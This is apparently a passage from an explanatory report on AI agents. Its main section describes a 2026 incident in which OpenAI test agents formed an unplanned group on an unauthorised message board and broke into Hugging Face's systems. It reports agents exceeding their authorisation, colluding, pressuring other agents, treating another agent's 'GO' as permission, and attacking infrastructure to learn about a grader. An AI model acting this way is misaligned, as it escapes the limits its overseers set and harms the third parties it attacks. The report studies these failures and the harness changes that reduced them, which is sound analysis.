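The shop became more profitable in the second phase, but by then Anthropic had given it newer models, better tools and new instructions as well as an executive, and staff had grown tired of asking for discounts. Anthropic ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London, so it could have left one without an executive for comparison, but it reports no such test. All the figures are Anthropic's own, though they don't make its model look good. Many customers were trying to trick the agents, so an ordinary shop might see fewer of these failures.

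### A group that nobody designed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing went beyond their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant them to work alone. About 1,200 of them found ways to share an unauthorised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

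The main board began with a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget arrived. The first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the new agent took over the work.

This successor became a major coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to it. The successor also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets. The recruiters pressed these agents to run experiments that might make them fail their own tasks but would give the others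 useful information.

Mollick (2026) points out in *Agency and Agents* that each agent stopped when its budget ran out, so the agents were building something that would outlast any one of them. They developed rules for shared work, including the words "HOLD" and "VETO" and the ownership of a file by one agent. When the owner of one file stopped responding, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced the missing file. The owner later returned and thanked it. The rules worked less well in another case, when an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead because none had objected.

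These roles gave the agents no authority. OpenAI had authorised each agent to decide how to solve its own task, within limits set by the instructions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it recognised that its next action was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Some other agents read the board, judged the activity wrong and refused to take part.

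Agents in the group also wrongly concluded, from a paper about the test, that the grader would check how they had reached each answer. OpenAI's version checked only the answer, and most of the agents already had one that would have passed. They kept working for days, and attacked another company partly to learn about the grader, though this could not improve their scores. No agent could correct the mistake from experience, because each one stopped before it could see its result.

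No parent agent created this group, and nobody assigned its roles. Agents can therefore organise without one creating the others, and a harness that only blocked agents from creating other agents would not have prevented this. OpenAI may have contributed unintentionally. It trains models to work together on some tasks, and it believes the unauthorised communication began when they did the same in other settings. The agents were also similar, since about 95% of those in the attack ran the same model and many had similar tasks. A retailer that starts 20 refund agents separately but lets them all write in the same customer notes has given them a place to coordinate.

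This case has more independent evidence than the other group projects. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system five days before OpenAI announced its involvement. Wijk and colleagues, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, took no payment from OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. But OpenAI supplied those transcripts, and they contained far too much text for three people to read in six days, so the researchers relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They warn that these agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the attacking agents coordinated. The number of messages is therefore more certain than the account of who led whom.

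The 700 agents were a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI started. But when the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined. Neither figure shows how often agents would do this in ordinary use, because the tests ran with reduced safeguards and many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. In later tests, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions.

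That result suggests the harness and instructions mattered a great deal, but the impossible tasks or the training in teamwork may also have been necessary. No one knows how long the group would have lasted, because early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators could not find out why.
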